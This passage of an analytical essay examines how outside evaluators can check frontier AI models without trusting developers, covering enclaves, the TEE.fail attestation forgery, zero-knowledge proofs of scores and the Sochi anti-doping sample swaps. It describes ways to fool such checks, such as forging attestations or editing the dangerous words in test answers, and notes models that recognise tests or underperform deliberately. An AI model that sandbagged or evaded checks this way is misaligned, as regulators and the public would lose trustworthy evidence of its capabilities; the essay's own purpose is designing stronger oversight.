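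If Google had wanted to copy AVERI's prompts, it could have tried to hide an instruction to do so in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. It could also have secretly changed an operating system that AVERI couldn't rebuild, or used its own services to falsely attest that a machine was running an enclave. Google might not have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA for any of these.

There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to, since a few private prompts for a small model would hardly be worth the scandal if an employee reported it. But that means AVERI was relying on Google's honesty and self-interest, much as it would under a contract. Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' files stay private. That claim is stronger than the pilot supports if the evaluator is worried about Google itself.

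The pilot gave much better protection against accidental leaks. The prompts were readable only inside the enclave and at AVERI, so Google's usual logging systems had no readable text to save. Contracts do little to prevent such leaks, so an evaluator gains a good deal from an enclave even when the developer runs it.

Google and its partners could close the disclosed gaps. Google could rewrite the proprietary operations using public libraries, and it could build and sign its operating system in separate steps so that outsiders could repeat the build and compare the result. AVERI, or an organisation it trusts, could check the chip makers' signatures without going through Google. Trask and colleagues noted in their account of the 2024 trial that anyone could run an attestation service, as long as its users trusted the operator. These changes would let AVERI rely much less on Google's word, but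 the machine would still be in Google's data centre.

### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which a cloud company's own staff could have. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that a hobbyist could buy it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often dismissed such attacks as feasible only in a laboratory.

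The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as up to date and fully trusted. With these keys they could sign false attestations. They also ran AI workloads with no enclave protection and still passed the attestation check for NVIDIA's chips by presenting an attestation from a different computer. AMD's latest server processors were vulnerable too, despite a new feature meant to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

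Forged attestations are a bigger problem for an evaluator than the loss of secrets from one enclave. A dishonest operator could extract the keys from one machine in private, then use them months later to forge attestations for another, unprotected machine. The evaluator would find that the certificate, the random number and the hashes all matched, and would send its questions to a computer whose memory the operator could read.

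The manufacturers do not regard this as a flaw they must fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published that month, Intel maintained that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, and they expect the weakness to last.

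Schneier replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. The manufacturers are right that their technical documents exclude physical attacks, but customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator, which keeps the machine in its building. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, but users who already trust the provider have much less reason to use an enclave.

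TEE.fail also weakens the argument that a cloud operator would need the manufacturer's help to break into an enclave. An operator willing to spend $1,000 and tamper with its own machine might not need Intel's help. The 2026 pilot used TDX, one of the technologies the researchers broke.

### Who holds the machine

Because physical access is enough to defeat an enclave, the choice of host decides which side carries the risk:

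| Who holds the machine | What a dishonest host could take | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The questions | The evaluator |
| The evaluator | The weights | The developer |
| A separate cloud company | Both | Both sides |

Developers will usually prefer to host the enclave. When Google ran it, Google's weights never left its buildings, so TEE.fail added risk only to AVERI's prompts. If AVERI had held the machine, one successful attack could have let someone steal Google's model.

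A separate cloud company hosting the test has less reason to steal from either side, and the evaluator doesn't have to worry that the host owns the model. However, the developer has to give one more organisation physical access to its weights. That may be a small concession for a developer that already rents computers from a cloud company, since its weights are already in that company's data centres. Google would be giving up more because it has its own data centres.

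Some enclave users have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which users accept only specific processors that they know are in a secure place. A location check guards against a stranger running a server at home. It would not have helped AVERI, because the machine was supposed to be in Google's data centre.

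A list of approved processors would help an evaluator more if the evaluator could also control access to them. The two sides could choose one machine together, record its identity, and keep it in a locked room that neither could enter alone. An attacker with a key extracted from another chip would then fail the identity check, and would have to get into the room to attack the right one. This arrangement would rely on locks and seals as well as cryptography.

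*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that would release model weights only to approved hardware. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. The standard would also need to guard against forged attestations, since its reliability depends on them being genuine.

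*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This doesn't show that the enclave itself failed, since a prompt can leak before it gets there or after it leaves, but it gives evaluators a reason to examine the whole route their questions take.

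An auditor can compare a saved attestation with the published source code long after the enclave has shut down. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 design, would put attested results in a public registry.

### Looking inside the model

Both pilots only sent prompts to a model and collected its answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is no longer enough, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If so, evaluators would need to examine the model's activations. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders rarely get such access and that it depends on the developer's discretion.

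*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes giving evaluators limited access to a model inside an enclave. The evaluator would work through a standard interface that returned measurements of the model's internal activity but never its weights. Separate controls would examine everything that left the enclave and limit how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal includes three ways of dividing trust between the parties, in the hope that more developers would find one acceptable.

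The limits on what leaves the enclave are essential, because activations can reveal weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of activations x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. Suppose each list has 8,000 numbers, and an evaluator records both x and y for 8,000 tokens. If these give enough independent equations, the evaluator can calculate the whole table:

W = YX⁻¹,

where the columns of X and Y are the recorded lists. A text of 8,000 tokens is only about as long as a magazine article. Recording errors would make the answer less exact, but a developer could hardly allow unlimited recording on both sides of such a step.

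The interface could instead return the result of an analysis. A probe might reduce the activations to one number per question, showing how strongly they resemble those of a model that has recognised a test. A thousand questions would produce a thousand numbers, far too few to reconstruct a large model. But evaluators often don't know in advance what to look for. If each new analysis needed the developer's approval, the developer would also learn something about the evaluator's methods.

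The proposal says that the enclave technology is ready for production but that the interface still has to be built and tested. Given TEE.fail, the claim of readiness seems too optimistic for a host that one side distrusts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a similar gap across the field, where the secure auditing infrastructure in use falls short of what is already possible.

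Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the test on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used. The design lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model, see which of its specialised parts handle each token, and measure how sensitive an answer is to each part of the question. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters from Z.ai, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, using an analysis tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

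The enclave made the work 33% to 38% slower. Most of that penalty came from the way the analysis tool needs the model to run. Normally the AI chips record the hundreds of small operations needed for each token, then replay them all after a single instruction from the main processor. The tool has to copy out activations between operations, so it turns the recording off. The main processor must then send every instruction separately, and the enclave encrypts all this extra traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma give timings for each set-up, with the penalty for GLM-5.1 where they list it separately:

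| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Penalty | Penalty for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 7% |
| Recording turned off, no analysis tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | – |
| Recording turned off, with analysis tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33% |

Most of the delay comes from turning off the recording and adding the tool, which together make the model about 3.5 times slower even on an ordinary machine. With the enclave as well, a run takes almost five times as long as normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers under study, which would reduce both slowdowns. An evaluator with a few thousand questions could probably tolerate the delay anyway.

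### Models spread over many chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure evaluation in enclaves was one to four years away. NVIDIA's H100 could already protect a model on one chip, but the largest models need more memory than any single chip has. Extending the protection to several chips looked manageable. It was less clear how well the protection would withstand a determined attacker, and making it strong enough might require new chips.

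Pour Demain's test a year later showed that eight chips in one machine can work together. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.1 takes up about 744 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight H200s. At the same precision, a model with three trillion parameters would need at least 22 H200s, or three such machines. The evaluator would have to check an attestation for every machine and chip, and the machines would have to encrypt everything they sent one another. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as the next step.

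Encrypting the traffic doesn't hide its timing. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the pattern of communication between chips could reveal proprietary information about an AI system. A separate cloud company hosting the test might learn something about how the developer divided its model among the chips, even if it couldn't read the weights. If the developer is the host, it can't learn anything new about its own model from these patterns, but it might learn roughly how long the evaluator's questions and the model's answers are.

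Until larger clusters work, developers can put only their smaller models in an enclave, but the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the largest models. Cyberattack tests also need a practice network for the model to attack. If that network were outside the enclave, its operator could watch the attack and work out much of the test. The evaluator would therefore have to run the practice computers in the same enclave or in enclaves of their own.

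## Proof that outsiders can check

The developer and the evaluator can check an enclave's attestation before they upload anything. A customer or a legislator who reads the score a year later had no part in the test and may trust neither party. That reader needs evidence that a particular model received the score on a particular test, and that the developer is now selling the same model.

### Attestable audits

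Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a system that would supply this evidence. It has three protocols, all of which run in enclaves and end with a signed statement:

| Protocol | What the enclave does | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Compresses the developer's model | The hashes of the full and compressed models |
| AttestableAudit | Runs the evaluator's test on the compressed model | The hashes of that model and the test, and the score |
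| Inference | Answers a customer's prompt | The model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score |

Prepare compresses the model because the prototype's enclaves had too little memory for a full-sized one. The enclave stores each weight with fewer bits, hashes the model before and after compression, and signs both hashes. Schnabl and colleagues argue that testing the compressed model therefore validly approximates testing the full one, but the attestation proves only that one file came from the other. Compression usually makes a model slightly worse, so a dangerous-capability evaluation of the compressed model tends to understate what the full model can do.

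The same protocol could also link the tested version of a model to the released one. Evaluators often test a version with its safeguards removed. If the safeguards come from training, that version has a different hash from the released one, and an outsider comparing the two hashes would conclude that the developer had switched models. Schnabl and colleagues mention that Prepare could also cover fine-tuning. An enclave could therefore remove the safeguards itself and sign both hashes.

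In AttestableAudit, the developer and the evaluator each check the new enclave and send it encrypted files. The test runs in a sandbox, which stops the evaluator's code and the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It produces one overall score. The evaluator has agreed on the code and questions with a regulator beforehand, so at least one outside body has read them, but everyone else sees only their hash.

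In the paper's main text, the enclave signs the score together with the two hashes, but in the pseudocode it signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. A system built from the pseudocode would let someone put a false score beside a genuine attestation.

The score also has to come from code inside the enclave. In the 2026 pilot with Gemini, AVERI's staff read and graded the answers themselves. An enclave could have attested to those answers, but not to the grades people gave them afterwards.

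The inference step links the test score to the model that customers use. The enclave fetches the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Each reply comes with its own attestation. Suppose a model passes a biological weapons test and later gives a customer dangerous instructions. The customer can take the signed record to a regulator, and the developer can't plausibly claim that another model wrote the reply. For this to work, the developer must serve its customers from enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than using one for a test.

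### The public log

The attestations go into a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but can't quietly edit. In the usual design, the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. With a million entries this takes 20 rounds, so 20 hashes are enough to show that a given entry is in the list. If the operator deletes or changes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the one readers saved earlier. The operator could still show different lists to different readers, who can catch this by comparing their final hashes.

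A log makes it harder to test many versions and report only the best score, as Meta could do on Chatbot Arena, but only if every test leaves an entry. In AttestableAudit, the entry that identifies the model appears at the end of the test, so whoever runs the machine could switch it off when a test seemed to be going badly, and no entry would show which model was tested. The enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts, but it hasn't received the model yet. It would be safer to log the hashes of the model and the test before the first question, so that an abandoned test would leave an entry with no result.

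### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of articles) and ToxicChat (prompts that may draw a toxic reply). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave, and ran a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA GPU.

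| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that compares the GPU with the 4-core processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

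Most of the extra cost came from running without an AI chip. The enclave only doubled the price, because it needed a larger machine. In Pour Demain's 2026 test, which used enclaves on AI chips, a model about 90 times larger ran 7% slower than normal, so cost is no longer a strong objection.

The enclave doesn't seem to have lowered the accuracy, since the compressed model did about as badly outside it. Part of the loss came from answers that the grading code couldn't read. Excluding those answers raises the model's score in the enclave from 51.4% to 57.4%. An attestation would still have certified the lower score, even though some of the shortfall reflects formatting rather than knowledge.

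Forgery is a bigger worry, because a dishonest host with attestation keys like those the TEE.fail researchers extracted could enter a false score in the log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. An attacker would then have to break every system to fake all the results. But each enclave would hold the weights and questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both.

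### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to whole evaluations. The developer first publishes H(W), a hash of its weights W. For each question xᵢ it then publishes the model's answer f(xᵢ, W) and a proof that weights with this hash produce that answer. Finally, it can combine the proofs into a single one that covers the score,

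S = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, yᵢ is the correct answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't.

The developer could instead publish all the separate proofs. Readers could then study the individual answers and find, for example, that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does badly on some groups of people. But rivals could also use the answers to train a copy of the model.

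Outsiders can check such a proof because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, W and X, gives a third table, Y. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

W(Xr) = Yr.

If each table has 8,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 512 billion multiplications, while the check takes 192 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and the vector r is chosen at random, a wrong product Y passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion when p is near 2³¹. In this simple form, the checker has to see the weights W. In a zero-knowledge system, the developer first commits to its numbers, then answers random challenges about them without revealing them.

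The first proofs were very slow to produce. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. They also needed a 219-gigabyte file to make the proofs. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. At 46 minutes per token, one machine would need 16 days to prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers.

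Later systems handle far larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, another 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, after 986 seconds of preparation. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked on the much smaller GPT-2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts their proving time at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took from 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 to 526 seconds for the large one, with only 16 tokens of text.

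In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that just one system had proved this model's output before, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Sable, released the same month by Solberg at MoonMath.ai, is of similar speed:

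| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

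Sable is meant for open-weight models, where the main question is whether a company is running the model it advertises. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

It is now feasible to prove an evaluation with FlashProve, which would take about 78 minutes on one chip for 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each. An outsider would have to download 9.4 gigabytes and would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes to check the proofs. These figures assume single-token answers, which are what a FlashProve proof covers by default. Solberg notes that FlashProve has an optional check for longer replies that is less strict about each token. This check also accepts a shortened reply as genuine, so in a weapons test a developer could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part.

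According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Linking the score to the product

Proving every reply to customers would cost 72 to 94 times the normal amount, which is far too expensive. South and colleagues propose that the developer answer at once and prove a reply later if a customer challenges it. At the 94-fold cost, proving one reply in 100 would nearly double the developer's computing bill, while proving one in 10,000 would add about 1%.

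A small number of random challenges can catch frequent cheating. If the developer sends 5% of requests to a different model, the chance that 59 challenges all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The developer mustn't know in advance which replies it will have to prove. If the model's answers involve some randomness, checking them also requires a record of the random numbers used. Sable's proofs cover these numbers, but FlashProve's don't.

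Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like FlashProve produce proofs about the wrong model. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and on how the software groups requests. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they use a converted version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at about 14% of positions, and cites figures of 7% and 9% for FlashProve. The effect on test scores can be small. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

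A developer could avoid the mismatch by selling the converted version, though that would mean changing the software it uses to serve customers. Song would leave that software alone and prove a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

Song wants cheating to almost certainly fail even if a developer makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, so the probability that the checks miss the wrong work in any one attempt has to fall to about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Each of three separate samples then needs 105 checks if half the work is wrong, or 691 if a tenth of it is.

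The default setting is one half, so a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this default to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, which makes almost all of the work wrong. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, the developer may care more about looking safe than about saving money. It could run the full model, then change the few words that made an answer dangerous. Song says the system doesn't prevent small changes of this kind. The method is therefore much better at exposing a company that secretly serves a cheaper model than one that edits its test answers.

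### Hiding the questions from the developer

The scheme by South and colleagues keeps the weights secret but makes the questions public. They also sketch a version for private tests that would publish only a hash of the questions and a proven score. The developer would still see the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs thus solve the evaluator's problem of model substitution, but they do not prevent the developer from leaking the questions.

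Secure multi-party computation can hide both files. The participants split every secret number into random-looking pieces and give them to different computers, which calculate on the pieces. Suppose the evaluator wants to hide the number 7, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. It gives 62 to one computer and 45 to another. Neither piece reveals anything alone, but they add up to 107, or 07. To multiply the secret by 3, each computer multiplies its own piece by 3, giving 86 and 35, which add up to 121, or 21.

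The computers can multiply a secret by 3 without exchanging messages because they all know the 3. But a model's weights are secret too, and multiplying two secrets requires the computers to exchange messages. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the method's considerable overhead to this communication. If a model had 60 layers and each needed ten exchanges, a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange would add 30 seconds to every token. A 1,000-token answer would take more than eight hours, not counting the computation itself.

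Privacy depends on the computers' owners not pooling their pieces. If the developer runs one computer and the evaluator runs the other, each has a good reason not to share them. But as South and colleagues point out, the method gives the public no proof that the calculation was correct. Even if both participants are satisfied, outsiders still have to take their word for the score.

### Publishing questions with hashed answers

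In *Hashmarks* (2023), Bricman proposed a much simpler way to let outsiders check a model's answers. The evaluator publishes each question with a hash of the correct answer. Anyone can put the question to a model, hash the reply and compare the two hashes. Nobody has to hand over weights or run special hardware, and the answer key stays hidden from people who don't already know the answers.

The scheme is weak because the published hash lets an attacker check guesses. An evaluator can protect an ordinary commitment by adding a secret random value, but here readers must be able to hash a model's reply themselves, so any added value has to be public. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, an attacker can hash all 10,000 names. A deliberately slow hash function that took a second per guess would delay the attacker by less than three hours. Someone with a shortlist of plausible answers,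 perhaps from an AI model, could use the published hash to find out which is right. In a weapons test, that confirmation might be the most valuable part of the answer key.

Longer answers are harder to guess but also harder to score. "Bacillus anthracis" and "B. anthracis" name the same bacterium but have different hashes, and no two experts would describe a laboratory procedure in identical words. The method works best when an answer has one exact form and too many possible values to try, such as a long number the model must calculate. Few questions about biological weapons have such answers. The questions are also public, so developers can train on them and readers can learn from them. *Hashmarks* acknowledges that the balance between testing knowledge and spreading it is imperfect.

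### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues accept that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could train a model on the test questions and then produce a valid proof that it answered them correctly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the more likely problem is a score that is too low, because the evaluator used poor prompts or the model deliberately underperformed. The proof of that score would also be valid.

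Outsiders can't judge a private test from its hash. Once an evaluator retires a set of questions, it can publish them so that readers can check them against the hash in the log and decide whether the test was any good. Questions about weapons may never be safe to publish, so the public would have to rely on a regulator or other cleared experts who had read them.

A matching hash also covers only the weights. The same model may be more dangerous with web access and laboratory software than it was when tested without them. Unless the attested code includes those tools, a customer can verify that the weights match and still be using a more capable product than the one tested.

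A proof about one model also cannot rule out the existence of another. A developer could publish flawless evidence about the version it sells while its own staff use a stronger one that no outsider has tested. Constantin reports that regulators might use FlashProve to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. They would first need a complete list of the chips, because proofs from 10,000 of them would not show what is running on one the company left off.

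## Anti-doping: sealed bottles, split samples and the Sochi swaps

Sports authorities have a custody problem much like the AI evaluator's, and for decades they have used bottles, seals and signed forms to address it. An athlete gives urine to an official, and a laboratory in another city or country analyses it. Everyone else has to trust that the urine came from that athlete and that nobody has tampered with it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules and accredits the laboratories, while national agencies and sports federations collect most of the samples.

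WADA's *International Standard for Testing and Investigations* (2022) governs sample collection, and its *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021) governs analysis. An amendment in April 2026 requires athletes to rest for one hour after exercise, down from two, before giving certain blood samples (Sport Resolutions, 2026). New versions of both standards take effect on 1 January 2027, but the basic steps for collecting urine stay the same.

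### From the athlete to the laboratory

The 2027 text of WADA's *International Standard for Testing* sets out the steps for collecting a urine sample. The athlete picks a collection vessel from several and checks that its seals are intact. An official of the same sex watches the urine leave the athlete's body, since an athlete could otherwise bring somebody else's. The athlete then chooses a kit containing two bottles, A and B, and checks with the doping control officer that the code numbers match. The athlete pours at least 30 millilitres into B, then at least 60 into A, and seals both. *The sample collection process in 5 steps*, from Bulgaria's Anti-Doping Centre, gives the same pouring order.

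Letting the athlete choose the kit protects against a dishonest officer. If someone has doctored one kit in ten, an athlete choosing at random will pick it only one time in ten. To be sure the athlete picked a doctored kit, that person would have to doctor all of them, which would increase the risk of discovery.

The bottles must be transparent, carry a unique number and have a sealing system that shows tampering. They must also have a feature that proves they are genuine, since a cheat could otherwise replace the whole bottle. An accredited institution independent of the manufacturer must test most of these properties.

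The officer measures the specific gravity of the leftover urine (its density compared with water) to check whether the sample is too dilute to analyse. The officer records the reading on the doping control form, along with the code number, volume, time of sealing, and any medicines and supplements the athlete took in the past seven days. The athlete can add complaints about the procedure. Both sign the form, and the athlete is entitled to a copy.

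The laboratory receives the code number and much of this information, including the athlete's sport and sex, but no name. Its staff therefore can't easily favour a friend or target a rival. At a small event, though, the sport, the sex and the time of sealing might match only a few athletes.

The collecting body keeps a chain-of-custody record and confirms that the samples arrived. If something may have gone wrong in transit, it checks the record, and the authority that ordered the test considers whether to void the sample.

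### Two bottles in one laboratory

The laboratory first screens urine from the A bottle for a wide range of substances. If it finds something suspicious, it analyzes the A sample again to confirm the result. The athlete can then ask for a test of the B bottle, which has stayed sealed, and can attend when the laboratory opens it and takes out urine.

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes several changes to this stage. From January, the athlete or a representative can also watch later steps of the B analysis if they ask and the laboratory's director agrees. If the timing is too tight for either to attend, an independent witness takes their place. Fewer other people are allowed in the room.

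A split sample is good at revealing honest mistakes, because the B bottle will probably give a different result if a technician mixed up two A samples or contaminated one. The 2027 standard adds a comment that a negative B result doesn't necessarily mean the A result was wrong, so the laboratory should do the B analysis soon. The rules about proof determine how such a disagreement affects the athlete's case.

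Both bottles, however, are stored at the same laboratory. An athlete who doubts the laboratory's competence can watch a second analysis, but dishonest staff have access to both bottles long before the athlete arrives.

Laboratories also keep samples after the first analysis so that they can retest them when better methods or new information become available. The body that requests long-term storage must pay for it. The kits must last at least ten years, withstand −80°C and survive three cycles of freezing and thawing. After opening a bottle, a laboratory must be able to reseal it with a new numbered seal.

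Under the 2027 rules, a laboratory that has reported a positive A sample and received no instructions about the B sample must tell WADA and put both samples into long-term storage. A laboratory may also store dried blood spots without testing them first, if the authority requested this in advance and collected them along with urine. These untested spots resemble a reserve set in an AI evaluation.

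### Samples that test the laboratory

WADA regularly sends laboratories urine and blood samples whose contents it knows. A laboratory has to perform satisfactorily on these samples to gain and keep accreditation (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024, *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*). In a blind test, the staff know that a sample is a test but not what it contains. In a double-blind test, the sample arrives with the usual kit and paperwork, so the staff can't tell it from an athlete's and have no reason to take special care.

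WADA needs to send a fair number of these test samples to expose a careless laboratory. A laboratory that misses a tenth of all positive samples would still correctly identify five out of five positive test samples 59% of the time (0.9⁵). WADA would need to send 29 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one miss.

Reporting a drug that isn't there is a particularly serious failure because it can end an innocent athlete's career. Under the 2021 standard, if a false positive had consequences for an athlete, WADA's laboratory experts recommended provisionally suspending the laboratory or provisionally restricting its testing. From January 2027, the laboratory must immediately stop the affected analyses, tell its customers and correct the fault. WADA can send it extra test samples or inspect it at the laboratory's expense, and can make the failure public. If the laboratory doesn't fix the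 problem in time, the experts recommend a restriction or suspension. WADA can also revoke its accreditation. The new procedure gives laboratories less reason to hide mistakes, but relies more on them to act when they find one.

From January, WADA will also be able to send double-blind samples during major events without waiting for the organiser to request them.

Double-blind samples are poor at catching a laboratory that cheats only for certain people. From at least 2011, the Moscow laboratory falsified results for Russian athletes on the instructions of the Ministry of Sport, which chose the positive samples to "save". A double-blind sample doesn't come from an athlete the ministry would want to protect, so the laboratory could report it correctly, pass WADA's test and go on hiding protected athletes' positive results.

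### How sealed bottles came to hold different urine

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory's former director, told the New York Times that Russia had swapped urine samples during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. *The Independent Person Reports* (McLaren, 2016), published in July, found that the Ministry of Sport had directed the scheme with help from the FSB (Russia's security service), the training centre for the national teams, and the Moscow and Sochi laboratories. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) gave a fuller account in December. Much of the account of what happened inside the laboratory comes from Rodchenkov, and the physical evidence comes from tests that McLaren commissioned.

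Well before the Games, the ministry drew up a list of protected athletes who would be taking Rodchenkov's "cocktail" of drugs. Each athlete gave several urine samples while clean, at different times of day. The Moscow laboratory checked that the samples contained no drugs, and the FSB took them to its command centre next to the Sochi laboratory. Rodchenkov saw three or four full-size freezers there, holding bottles in shopping bags labelled with the athletes' surnames.

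During the Games, protected athletes photographed their doping control forms and sent the pictures to an official at the training centre. This defeated the anonymity rule, because the form links a name to a code number. Athletes had the right to see and keep the form as a sensible safeguard against a dishonest officer, but the conspirators used that right to get the information they needed. The form also recorded the specific gravity of the original urine. An FSB agent fetched the right athlete's clean urine and left it to thaw naturally, since heating could damage it. Rodchenkov's deputy then added salt or water until its specific gravity matched the figure on the form.

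Only one laboratory employee had access to the store that held the B bottles. According to Rodchenkov, this man carried the selected bottles out in his coat pocket and put them with the A bottles in a secure room. At night, after the last foreign staff had left, he passed the A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to colleagues. The FSB had found a way to remove the caps, which were supposed to come off only when broken. The conspirators replaced the urine, closed the bottles and passed them back.

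The building's security did little to stop the swaps. A nearby fire exit had an alarm and a camera, but the bottles went through the wall. The FSB agent posed as a maintenance engineer and had clearance to use the rear door. A visitor checking the store in the morning would have found every bottle in place, with the right number and an apparently intact seal.

### Marks, salt and DNA

McLaren used three kinds of evidence to find out which bottles the conspirators had opened. His expert took caps off bottles of the same kind, then used a microscope to compare the marks left inside those caps with marks on the Sochi bottles. A London laboratory measured how much salt the urine contained and compared its DNA with DNA from other samples from the same athletes.

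| Evidence | What McLaren had examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks inside caps, Olympics | 96 B bottles from protected athletes | Marks on all 96 |
| Marks inside caps, Paralympics | 21 bottles from seven athletes | Marks on 18; sediment hid the inside of the other three |
| Salt, Olympics | 96 samples from protected athletes | 6 with impossibly much, 2 with impossibly little |
| DNA, athletes on the original list | 16 samples | No mismatch |
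| DNA, athletes added late | 12 athletes | Male DNA in the urine of two women |

The swappers added salt so that the clean urine would match the specific gravity recorded on the form. Raising a litre of urine from 1.010 to 1.020 with table salt alone takes about 14 grams, more than most people excrete in a day. If the clean urine already had nearly the right density, a pinch was enough and the result looked normal. That explains why only 8 of the 96 samples had impossible salt levels. All eight came from bottles with marks inside the caps.

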